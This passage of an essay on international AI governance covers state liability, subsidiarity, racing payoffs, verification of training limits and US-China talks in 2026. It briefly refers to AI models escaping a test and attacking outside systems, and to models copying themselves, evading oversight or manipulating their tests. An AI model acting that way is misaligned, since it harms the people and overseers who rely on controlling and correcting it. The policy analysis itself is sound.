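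Kratsios's fear of tyranny is most convincing for rules that need strong enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the mechanisms offering the strongest enforcement also raise the most severe political objections. If chips contained a remote off switch, the few states that produce them would control a vital part of the economy, and at present most of that control would belong to the United States. A treaty could require several governments to agree before anyone used the switch, but a country that buys all its chips would have to trust that the makers had left no way to bypass that requirement. A duty to report doesn't raise these worries because it gives no one the power to turn off another country's chips.

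### The duty not to harm other countries

States owe each other some care even if they have signed nothing about AI. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The United States and Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes fumes to injure another state or the people and property there. It limited this rule to cases "of serious consequence" with "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Canada had to pay compensation, and the smelter had to control its emissions.

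The International Court of Justice soon applied a similar idea outside pollution. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, it held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. Later cases confirmed a general duty to prevent environmental harm across borders. This duty flows from "the due diligence required of a State in its territory", according to a passage quoted by the Institut de Droit International (2023). The legal scholar Maljean-Dubois considers this no-harm rule firmly established as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

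McIntyre explains in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* that the rule judges what a state did to prevent harm, rather than making it pay for every accident. McIntyre adds that this standard can be uncertain in practice. Under a 2025 resolution of the Institut de Droit International on the environment beyond national borders, the standard depends on factors including the probability and size of the risk, scientific knowledge, available technology and each state's resources. By that reasoning, the United States would owe more care over AI than a poor country with one small developer.

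Several scholars think such duties extend to AI. Coco and Dias (2023), in *'Handle with Care'*, apply states' due diligence obligations to the technology. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from human rights law that a state must protect life against AI even if humans have lost control of the system, and that this duty covers people abroad when the threat starts on its territory. The argument is plausible, since the Corfu Channel judgment applied such a duty to a harm other than fumes, but it still rests on scholars' reasoning by analogy.

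If the Hugging Face break-in had gone differently and OpenAI's escaped models had damaged a company in Paris, France would have struggled to make a case against the United States.

1. France would have to show serious harm. Stolen test answers would probably not be enough, while a hospital without working computers might be.
2. It would have to show that the American models caused the harm. OpenAI's own announcement would settle this, but a less candid developer might say nothing.
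3. It would have to show that the American government had been careless. Before July 2026, Washington could have said that nobody expected models to break out of a test and attack a company. After the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, that defence is much weaker.
4. It would need a court. The Trail Smelter tribunal could decide only because both governments had agreed to it, and neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

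Cause is harder to prove when more people are involved. Tran (2026) describes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from Meta. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but Meta's is unsettled. Because the model's weights are published, a criminal in a third country may also have altered it. Marques (2026) adds in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* that a model's internal workings may not reveal why it acted as it did.

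Argentina had similar trouble proving harm when it sued Uruguay over a pulp mill on their shared river. In 2010, the International Court of Justice ruled that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina about the project, but found no conclusive evidence that the mill had harmed the river. Proving that a government failed to give warning is much easier than proving that a factory or an AI model caused damage.

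States can agree to be liable for harm regardless of fault. *Transboundary harm*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, distinguishes this liability from state responsibility, which requires a wrongful act. Under a 1972 space treaty, for example, a state that launches an object must pay for damage the object does on the ground, however careful the state was. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

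Tran draws further lessons from nuclear power, where the law holds the plant's operator liable, while insurers and governments share the largest losses. Under similar strict liability for AI, victims would not have to prove that a developer was careless, but they would still have to identify the model that harmed them. If all frontier developers paid into a common fund, victims could receive money whichever model caused the harm, though each developer would have less reason to be careful. Tran doubts that rival powers would agree to binding liability and proposes no specific design. No fund could make up for the harm from an engineered pandemic, so compensation can only supplement prevention.

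### Consent, opt-outs and subsidiarity

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. In 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected the claim that a state abandons its sovereignty by making a treaty, because the right to make one is an attribute of sovereignty. This reasoning is a better reply to the objection about legal authority than to the one about democratic control, since a president may sign a treaty that still constrains voters twenty years later.

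Opt-outs let later governments decide whether to accept new rules. Changes to the World Health Organization's health regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, and the United States rejected a set of changes in July 2025. Members of the Montreal Protocol have less freedom to refuse changes. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind even those who voted against them.

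The harm that one country's opt-out does to the others depends on how each country's actions contribute to the overall risk. If ten countries contribute equally to a harm that is the sum of their contributions, and all but one keep an agreement to halve it, the agreement still achieves nine tenths of its aim. If the risk is a weakest-link one, the country that opts out may set the level of danger for all ten.

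Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest level of government able to do a job should do it. The EU's treaty turns this into a two-part test. In areas where the Union shares power with its members, it may act only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the Union can achieve it better. International action on hiring discrimination fails the first part because a national court can deal with it. International action on containing models during tests may pass because foreign victims depend on the developer's government for protection. A world body that could not inspect any labs would fail the second part, however serious the danger was.

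Nabil reaches a compatible conclusion in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. He thinks a single global AI agency would be too broad to handle such different problems and prefers updating existing UN bodies.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes how subsidiarity can fail over time. The paper discusses a hypothetical AI that helps to govern people, but an international agency could gain power in the same ways. Parliaments might give the agency a second job because it did the first one well, or the agency might find that its problem is connected to those of neighbouring bodies and expand, citing the need for coordination. Local authority shrinks even if each step is democratic. A treaty can slow this by listing the agency's powers and requiring every parliament to approve additions.

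The paper also defends a community's right to govern itself even when a higher authority would produce better results, because taking part in decisions has value in itself. This is a good reason to let a town run its own schools, even badly, but a weaker one for letting a country supervise its AI labs badly when most of the possible victims live elsewhere and had no say in the decision.

### What countries without frontier labs lose

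The absence of common rules does not let most countries decide for themselves. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, calls it a technology "developed by a few but deployed to many" (Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*). He sees states' demand for clear rules as a natural attempt to protect their agency and sovereignty. A parliament in a country where foreign AI is deployed keeps all its legal authority but has no say in whether a foreign lab tests its models properly, even though the country's people bear part of the risk.

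The country's access to AI also depends on others. On 12 June 2026, the American government moved to block people outside the United States from Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company abruptly suspended them worldwide, according to a Reuters report that Tao and Sun cite. A foreign hospital that relied on those models would have lost them, though its own government had no part in the decision.

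Kratsios proposes that such countries instead buy American data centres and chips and adapt open models to their own languages, and he promises that the result will belong to them. This would give them more technological freedom, at least for models that run on their own machines. But it would not protect them from a pathogen or an escaped agent, and nobody can recall the open models that make them independent.

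A common rule gives these countries control only if they have a real say in writing and enforcing it. If the United States and China wrote the rule and ran the inspections, everyone else would answer to one foreign regulator instead of two. They might still be safer, but a country that could only accept or reject the finished text would have to weigh that gain in safety against the technological freedom it gave up.

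### A checklist for common rules

The table below gives six questions for judging whether a proposed rule takes more authority than the risk it addresses requires. A rule takes too much if the answer to the first question is no, or if a more local or lighter rule would remove most of the risk. Poor answers to the last two questions are reasons to redesign the rule.

| Question | Duty to report serious incidents | Cap on training |
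|---|---|---|
| Does the harm cross borders, and is it hard to block? | Yes, for attacks and escaped agents | Yes, for pandemics and agents outside anyone's control, but not for most uses of the same models |
| Could national rules or a smaller group do the job? | Only partly, because foreign governments may never see a national report | The United States and China could cover most frontier training by themselves for now |
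| Which kinds of sovereignty does it reduce? | Mainly security, and only slightly | Potentially all four, by a lot |
| Would a lighter rule do most of the work? | Probably not | Perhaps, if better testing and containment are enough |
| Is it fair to latecomers? | Yes, with help for countries that lack investigators | No, unless the leaders share benefits or give up their strongest models |
| Can members correct it or leave without defeating it? | Yes | They can correct it, but one departure could defeat it |

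The reporting duty would let each government keep deciding what its labs may do, so even someone who shares Kratsios's view of self-government could accept it. A useful model is the 1986 nuclear convention, which requires states to notify countries that an accident could affect. It followed the Chernobyl accident, about which the Soviet Union had said nothing in public until Swedish workers detected the radiation. Reporting of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary under the convention, which made it easier for the military powers to join. An AI version could also exempt sensitive information, requiring a description of what happened and how to defend against it but not model weights or the details of unrepaired software flaws. It would have to cover escapes that injure nobody, or it would repeat California's mistake and miss incidents like the one involving Hugging Face.

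The cap is much harder to justify, and the case for it depends on how likely a catastrophe is. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a limit designed for weapons would also restrict its economic uses. The right number is also uncertain. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes many of its numerical thresholds as best guesses that need further study. Any fixed amount of compute will also permit more capable models each year as developers learn to use it better.

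Someone who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone should still accept the cap, since no kind of sovereignty would survive that, but someone who thinks better containment would prevent nearly all the harm should reject it, because a lighter rule would do. Governments that are unsure could agree in advance on how to measure training and which test results would trigger a cap. They would give up little authority until those results appeared, but they would be relying on the tests to detect the danger in time.

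## Choosing an international arrangement and testing whether it would hold

Whether governments would keep an agreement on AI depends on what each expects to gain by breaking it. Suppose the United States and China must each choose between racing towards more powerful AI and holding back. On an arbitrary scale, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 20. If neither is ahead, each can expect 60, the average of those payoffs. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, so the expected value of an outcome is its payoff times the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

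A government fairly relaxed about the danger might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if both countries race, 15% if one does and 5% if neither does. A worried government might raise the first two figures to 60% and 50%. The table shows what a government can expect for itself under each set of beliefs.

| Belief about the danger | Own choice | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Race | 48 | 85 |
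| Relaxed | Hold back | 17 | 57 |
| Worried | Race | 24 | 50 |
| Worried | Hold back | 10 | 57 |

Two relaxed governments will both race. If its rival races, a government scores 48 by racing rather than 17 by holding back. If its rival holds back, it scores 85 by racing rather than 57 by holding back. Both therefore race and score 48, although each would have scored 57 if both had held back.

Two worried governments can do better, because if each trusts the other to hold back, neither gains by racing (57 for holding back against 50 for racing). But if each expects the other to race, both will race (24 for racing against 10 for holding back), so they can get stuck in the worse outcome. Holding back is the better choice for a government only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

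The two cases differ only in what the governments believe. With these payoffs, a government no longer gains by racing against a rival that is holding back once the chance of catastrophe with one racer exceeds 43%. If only one government is worried, both still race, because the worried one knows that the other will. Shared evidence about the danger may therefore support an agreement as much as clever drafting does.

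The table is based on an even race. With the relaxed beliefs, a country with a better than 64% chance of winning would gain more from a race than from a truce that left neither side ahead. With the worried beliefs, even a certain win is worth only 40, so the leading country should want the truce too.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) make a similar argument about a close race in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. After the Chinese company DeepSeek matched some recent American models, they argued that a country that might well lose has more to gain from calling the race off. Many Americans instead took DeepSeek's success as a reason to race harder. Goldstein and Salib accept that a contest can have "momentum", so that each extra step ahead is worth more than the last. A country far in front then has good reason to keep racing, but near a tie the first steps gain little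 and the rival can match them.

If U.S. chip controls lengthen the American lead, China has more reason to want a truce, but the United States has less reason to offer one.

### Four choices in designing an agreement

The first choice is which countries must join. The United States and China do most of the world's frontier training, so for now a limit agreed between them could cover most of it. Their agreement would not bind a third country that later tried to build a dangerous model, but that country would need advanced chips, and the few states that control the supply could refuse to sell them.

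However, a club of suppliers cannot replace Chinese membership. In November 2026, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about it, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles (Zeng, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: The Two Sides Remain in Communication on a Meeting of the Chinese and US Leaders*).

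Next, the members have to choose what to limit. They could limit the compute used in training, the abilities of the finished model, the way developers test it, or its release. Compute is the easiest to count, but a fixed amount produces more capable models each year. Limits on abilities address the danger more directly, but tests may miss some of them. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs. Developers would work as usual until the signs showed that a dangerous ability was arriving faster than the safeguards against it, then slow or pause specified kinds of work.

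The members also need a way to check compliance and a response to countries that cheat or stay out. The simplest response to cheating is for everyone else to stop complying, which works only if they find out in time. Trade penalties are another option. Under the relaxed beliefs, a country that races alone gains 28 points over mutual restraint, about half of what mutual restraint is worth to it. Few trade penalties would hurt the United States or China that much. The mid-sized country with one AI company is easier to deter because losing its export markets could cost it more than the company is worth.

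Rewards may work better than penalties on a large country. The United States could offer China advanced chips in return for inspections, but its current export controls give China no way to earn access through safer conduct. Such an offer may also be losing its appeal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

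### Four designs compared

| Design | What it needs | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Staff on both sides, and a shared idea of what counts as serious | Misunderstanding and slow responses after an accident | The accident itself |
| Common testing standards | Agreed tests, skilled testers and access to models | Careless releases | Dangerous models that stay inside a lab, unless the tests cover them |
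| Certification of whole jurisdictions, with trade conditions | Inspectors of national regulators, and large markets that will turn goods away | Regulatory arbitrage by smaller countries | A great power that can bear the penalty |
| Verified limits on large training runs | Records of chips, inspections and quick detection | Dangerous abilities that need a very large run | Small or hidden runs, and models that already exist |

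An incident channel would have been useful if the models that escaped from OpenAI's test in July had broken into a Chinese power company. Beijing might have taken the break-in for an attack by the American government. With a quick call, the American side could have explained what had happened and told the victims what to look for.

But a channel needs rules about when to use it. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, report that the number of documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Most of those would not interest a foreign government, and some of the rise may come from more reporting. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, says in *What Will the November China-US AI Dialogue Discuss?* that negotiators must define "major risk" and "serious loss of control".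 It says they must also decide which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined.

Common testing standards reduce the danger without requiring anyone to stop racing, so even relaxed governments might accept them. Under the relaxed beliefs, if tests halved every chance of catastrophe, two racing countries would each expect 54 instead of 48. That gain of 6 is two thirds of what each would gain if both held back. The standards would also be fairer to careful developers, because a company loses little ground by spending a month on testing if its rivals must do the same. Britain and the United States showed with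 Kimi K3 that two governments can test a model jointly, but they are close allies and neither had built the model.

Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed certifying jurisdictions in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Under their plan, a new International AI Organization would judge whether a country's regulator oversees AI properly. It would not license companies or individual models. Member states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country specialised chips. Membership could require both measures.

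The plan borrows from existing bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but banks treat listed countries with suspicion, so governments work hard to get off the lists. Certification would benefit the mid-sized country because its parliament could write its own law and its company could still sell abroad, as long as the regulator passed inspection.

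The import rule would be harder to apply to AI than to banking. Within a few years, the companies behind most exported goods may use some AI in design, accounts or customer service, and a customs officer cannot see which model a factory used. The rule would work better if it covered only AI services and a short list of products. The chip rule avoids this problem, since chips are easier to track.

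Verified limits on training runs could prevent the most harm because they apply before a dangerous model exists, but they also require the most work from inspectors.

### How inspectors could verify a limit on training

Inspectors would have to establish where the chips are and what they are being used for. To help locate them, each country could declare its large data centres and how many chips they hold. Others could check the declaration against sales records, electricity use and satellite images. The satellite study of Horinger showed that an outsider can detect a large site but can't tell exactly how large it is.

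The second task is harder, because training and serving customers look much alike from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If several are used together, a government that defeats one may still be caught by another. Baker and colleagues warn that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined opponents. Governments may be more willing to accept devices that only record what a chip did than devices that can switch it off remotely.

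How reliable inspections must be depends on the governments' beliefs. Suppose a relaxed government considers cheating, and inspectors who catch it do so early enough for its rival to start racing too. The government gets 85 if it cheats unnoticed, 48 if it is caught and 57 if it keeps the agreement. Cheating is therefore worse than complying when the chance of early detection is above 76%. Between two worried governments, cheating would leave the cheat worse off even if it were undetectable, so inspections mainly have to reassure each side that the other is still complying.

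Inspectors can reach such a figure by checking a random sample. Suppose a country divides a site's activity records into 1,000 pieces and falsifies ten of them to hide a training run. If inspectors can recognise a falsified piece and they check 100 at random, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten, which is too low. Checking 200 raises the chance to 89%.

These figures apply only to sites inspectors know about. A hidden site with a few thousand chips could pass for an ordinary industrial building, and its owners could train for longer to make up for having fewer chips. An agreement therefore has to set its limit high enough that any training run above it needs a site nobody could hide, but a higher limit also permits more dangerous models.

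Inspections can also be used for spying. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could count warheads on missiles without learning how the warheads worked. AI inspectors would need a similar way to confirm how much training a company had done without seeing the model's weights or the methods behind it.

### Promises that take effect when others match them

A government that is afraid to go first can make its promise conditional. Congress could pass a limit on AI training now, to take effect only when China has adopted the same limit and inspectors have confirmed it. If China never does, American labs carry on as before.

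With the payoffs above, a country loses nothing by making such a promise. If both countries promise, both hold back and each can expect 57. If either refuses, both race and each gets what it would have got without the promise. The worst outcome, in which one country holds back alone, can no longer happen by accident, but it can still happen if the other country cheats, so inspections are still needed.

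Because the promise is so easy to make, it is weak evidence of sincerity. A government that was sure its rival would refuse could make a generous offer for the publicity. The offer is more convincing if it comes as a finished law that specifies the limit, the method of inspection and the starting date.

The choice of condition can decide whether the promise ever takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. An AI limit that needed ratification by every country with a large data centre would probably fail in the same way. Fewer countries could block a limit that needed only the United States and China to ratify it, with others joining later. The test-ban treaty's monitoring stations have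 detected North Korean nuclear tests even though the treaty is not in force. Governments could likewise start the inspections for an AI agreement before any limit applied.

Countries can also restrain themselves in small, matched steps. Under the relaxed beliefs, a government that holds back while its rival races gets 17 instead of 48, a loss of 31 points. If the two sides divide their restraint into ten equal steps and check after each one, a government loses roughly 3 points the first time its rival breaks the deal. Small steps take longer, though, so they would be a poor choice if the dangerous model were only months away.

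### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments had talked about AI before. According to Fudan University, the effort began when their presidents met in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that those talks stalled. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

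China announced a new AI dialogue after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The United States had made no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

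The firmest commitment came from Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. It sets the next exchange for November. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American version calls AI "super intelligence" and schedules the next exchange "by November". The difference in timing matters a little, because a meeting before November might satisfy the American version but not the Chinese one.

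On 10 November, Bessent said that the channel was for rapid warnings about serious incidents and that the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that conversations had taken place "at a technical level" but that there was nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

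Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but said "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

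Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that this covered "any military decisions" and then that it covered only major operations. An automatic defence against incoming missiles would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement. Even a written agreement would be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or approved it without thinking.

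It is unclear whether the promised November session took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *China-US AI Dialogue: What to Discuss Next* (2026), an essay by Gilad Abiri, still described it as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had happened. The two sides may have held only the technical conversations that Rubio mentioned, or they may have held the session without announcing it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

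### The Manchester Compact and the United Nations

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

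The G20 is a sensible place to try, because it is much smaller than the United Nations and includes both the United States and China. But its declarations are not legally binding, and because its leaders decide by consensus, the text may have to be vague enough for Trump to accept. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI law. That order could weaken Britain's position, because a government has a better case for asking others to accept independent checks if its own companies already face them.

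The UN process has the widest membership. It was set up by General Assembly resolution 79/325, which created a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's reports inform policy without prescribing it. Zeng and colleagues describe the resolution and argue for a global system with the UN at its centre. In July 2026, the UN brought its 193 member states to Geneva for the dialogue's first session, which drew on the panel's first report (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026)).

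The panel could matter despite its lack of power. If governments race partly because they aren't very worried about the danger, a body of scientists that both Washington and Beijing take seriously could make them less willing to race. But it would have to persuade military and economic officials, and the American government has already rejected global governance of AI.

| Arrangement | What it obliges anyone to do | State in early December 2026 |
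|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | Meet and exchange views | Promised for November, no session announced |
| US-China incident channel | Set up a channel, with no published duty to use it | Staff and alert rules not public |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Nothing that the other side can enforce | Described by Bessent, with no published text |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | A British proposal for 2027 |
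| UN scientific panel | Panel members report, and states need not act | First report published |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nothing beyond discussion | First session held in July |

### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can point out that none of these arrangements would have stopped a training run. The United States and China have kept competing while they talked. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open after the meeting. Bessent's claim that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is an argument for racing.

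Past agreements also suggest that inspections may end just when they are most needed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Goldstein and Salib still use it as a precedent because it had worked for years and because its breakdown shows why treaty partners should reduce tensions over other issues. A sceptic could reply that the United States and China might fall out just as badly over Taiwan. An AI treaty would then fail during a crisis, when both governments would most want to use their strongest models.

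Goldstein and Salib's own proposal would be especially vulnerable to such a crisis. They want the two countries to build a joint frontier lab, with one American and one Chinese chief executive and equal shares of control. If the lab stayed ahead of everyone else, neither side would need to inspect every other model. But after a quarrel, each country would still have the lab's knowledge and a reason to use it to race against the other.

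Given these difficulties, MacCarthy and Schonander propose more modest talks, in which the participants would exchange technical practice on shared risks such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, but would not negotiate. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This makes a quarrel less likely, but it also means the United States cannot offer chips in return for inspections. The exchange could therefore improve safety without ever leading to a limit.

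### The case that agreement does not need trust

Wagman accepts that the two governments distrust each other and will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or military uses. But Wagman argues that they need to agree only on preventing catastrophe, since neither gains from an AI system that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon. Verification can be imperfect as long as cheating is likely enough to be discovered, and its consequences serious enough, that each side does better by complying.

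The 76% figure above is an example of that reasoning and shows that "likely enough" can be a demanding standard. Wagman's warning signs would also be hard to check. Other governments might notice a sudden rise in chip use, but they would need access to a company's records to see how much of its research was being done by AI, or whether its models were trying to manipulate their tests. Amodei's proposal would put independent evaluators inside the labs, but as Wagman points out, this does not tell Beijing what an American lab is doing. To provide that information, the evaluators would have to answer to both governments.

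Agreeing on the signs in advance gives both governments a reason to make the rule fair, because neither knows for certain who will be ahead when the signs appear. Wagman doesn't mention this advantage. Once the signs appear, the country in front will be tempted to dispute the measurements, so the agreement should name the tests and the people who run them before anyone knows the results.

Talks can also be worthwhile for a government that expects them to fail. Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, say the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing can learn about American AI in the same way. If each side learns that the other fears an accident more than it had assumed, both may move closer to the two-thirds confidence that holding back requires. But a side that learns the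 other is hiding something may race harder.

The incident channel is a low-risk way to test who is right. For it to work, the two governments must name the people who will answer, define a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting one. None of this would slow a lab or reveal a model's weights. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. If they cannot settle these details while relations are fairly warm, they are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.
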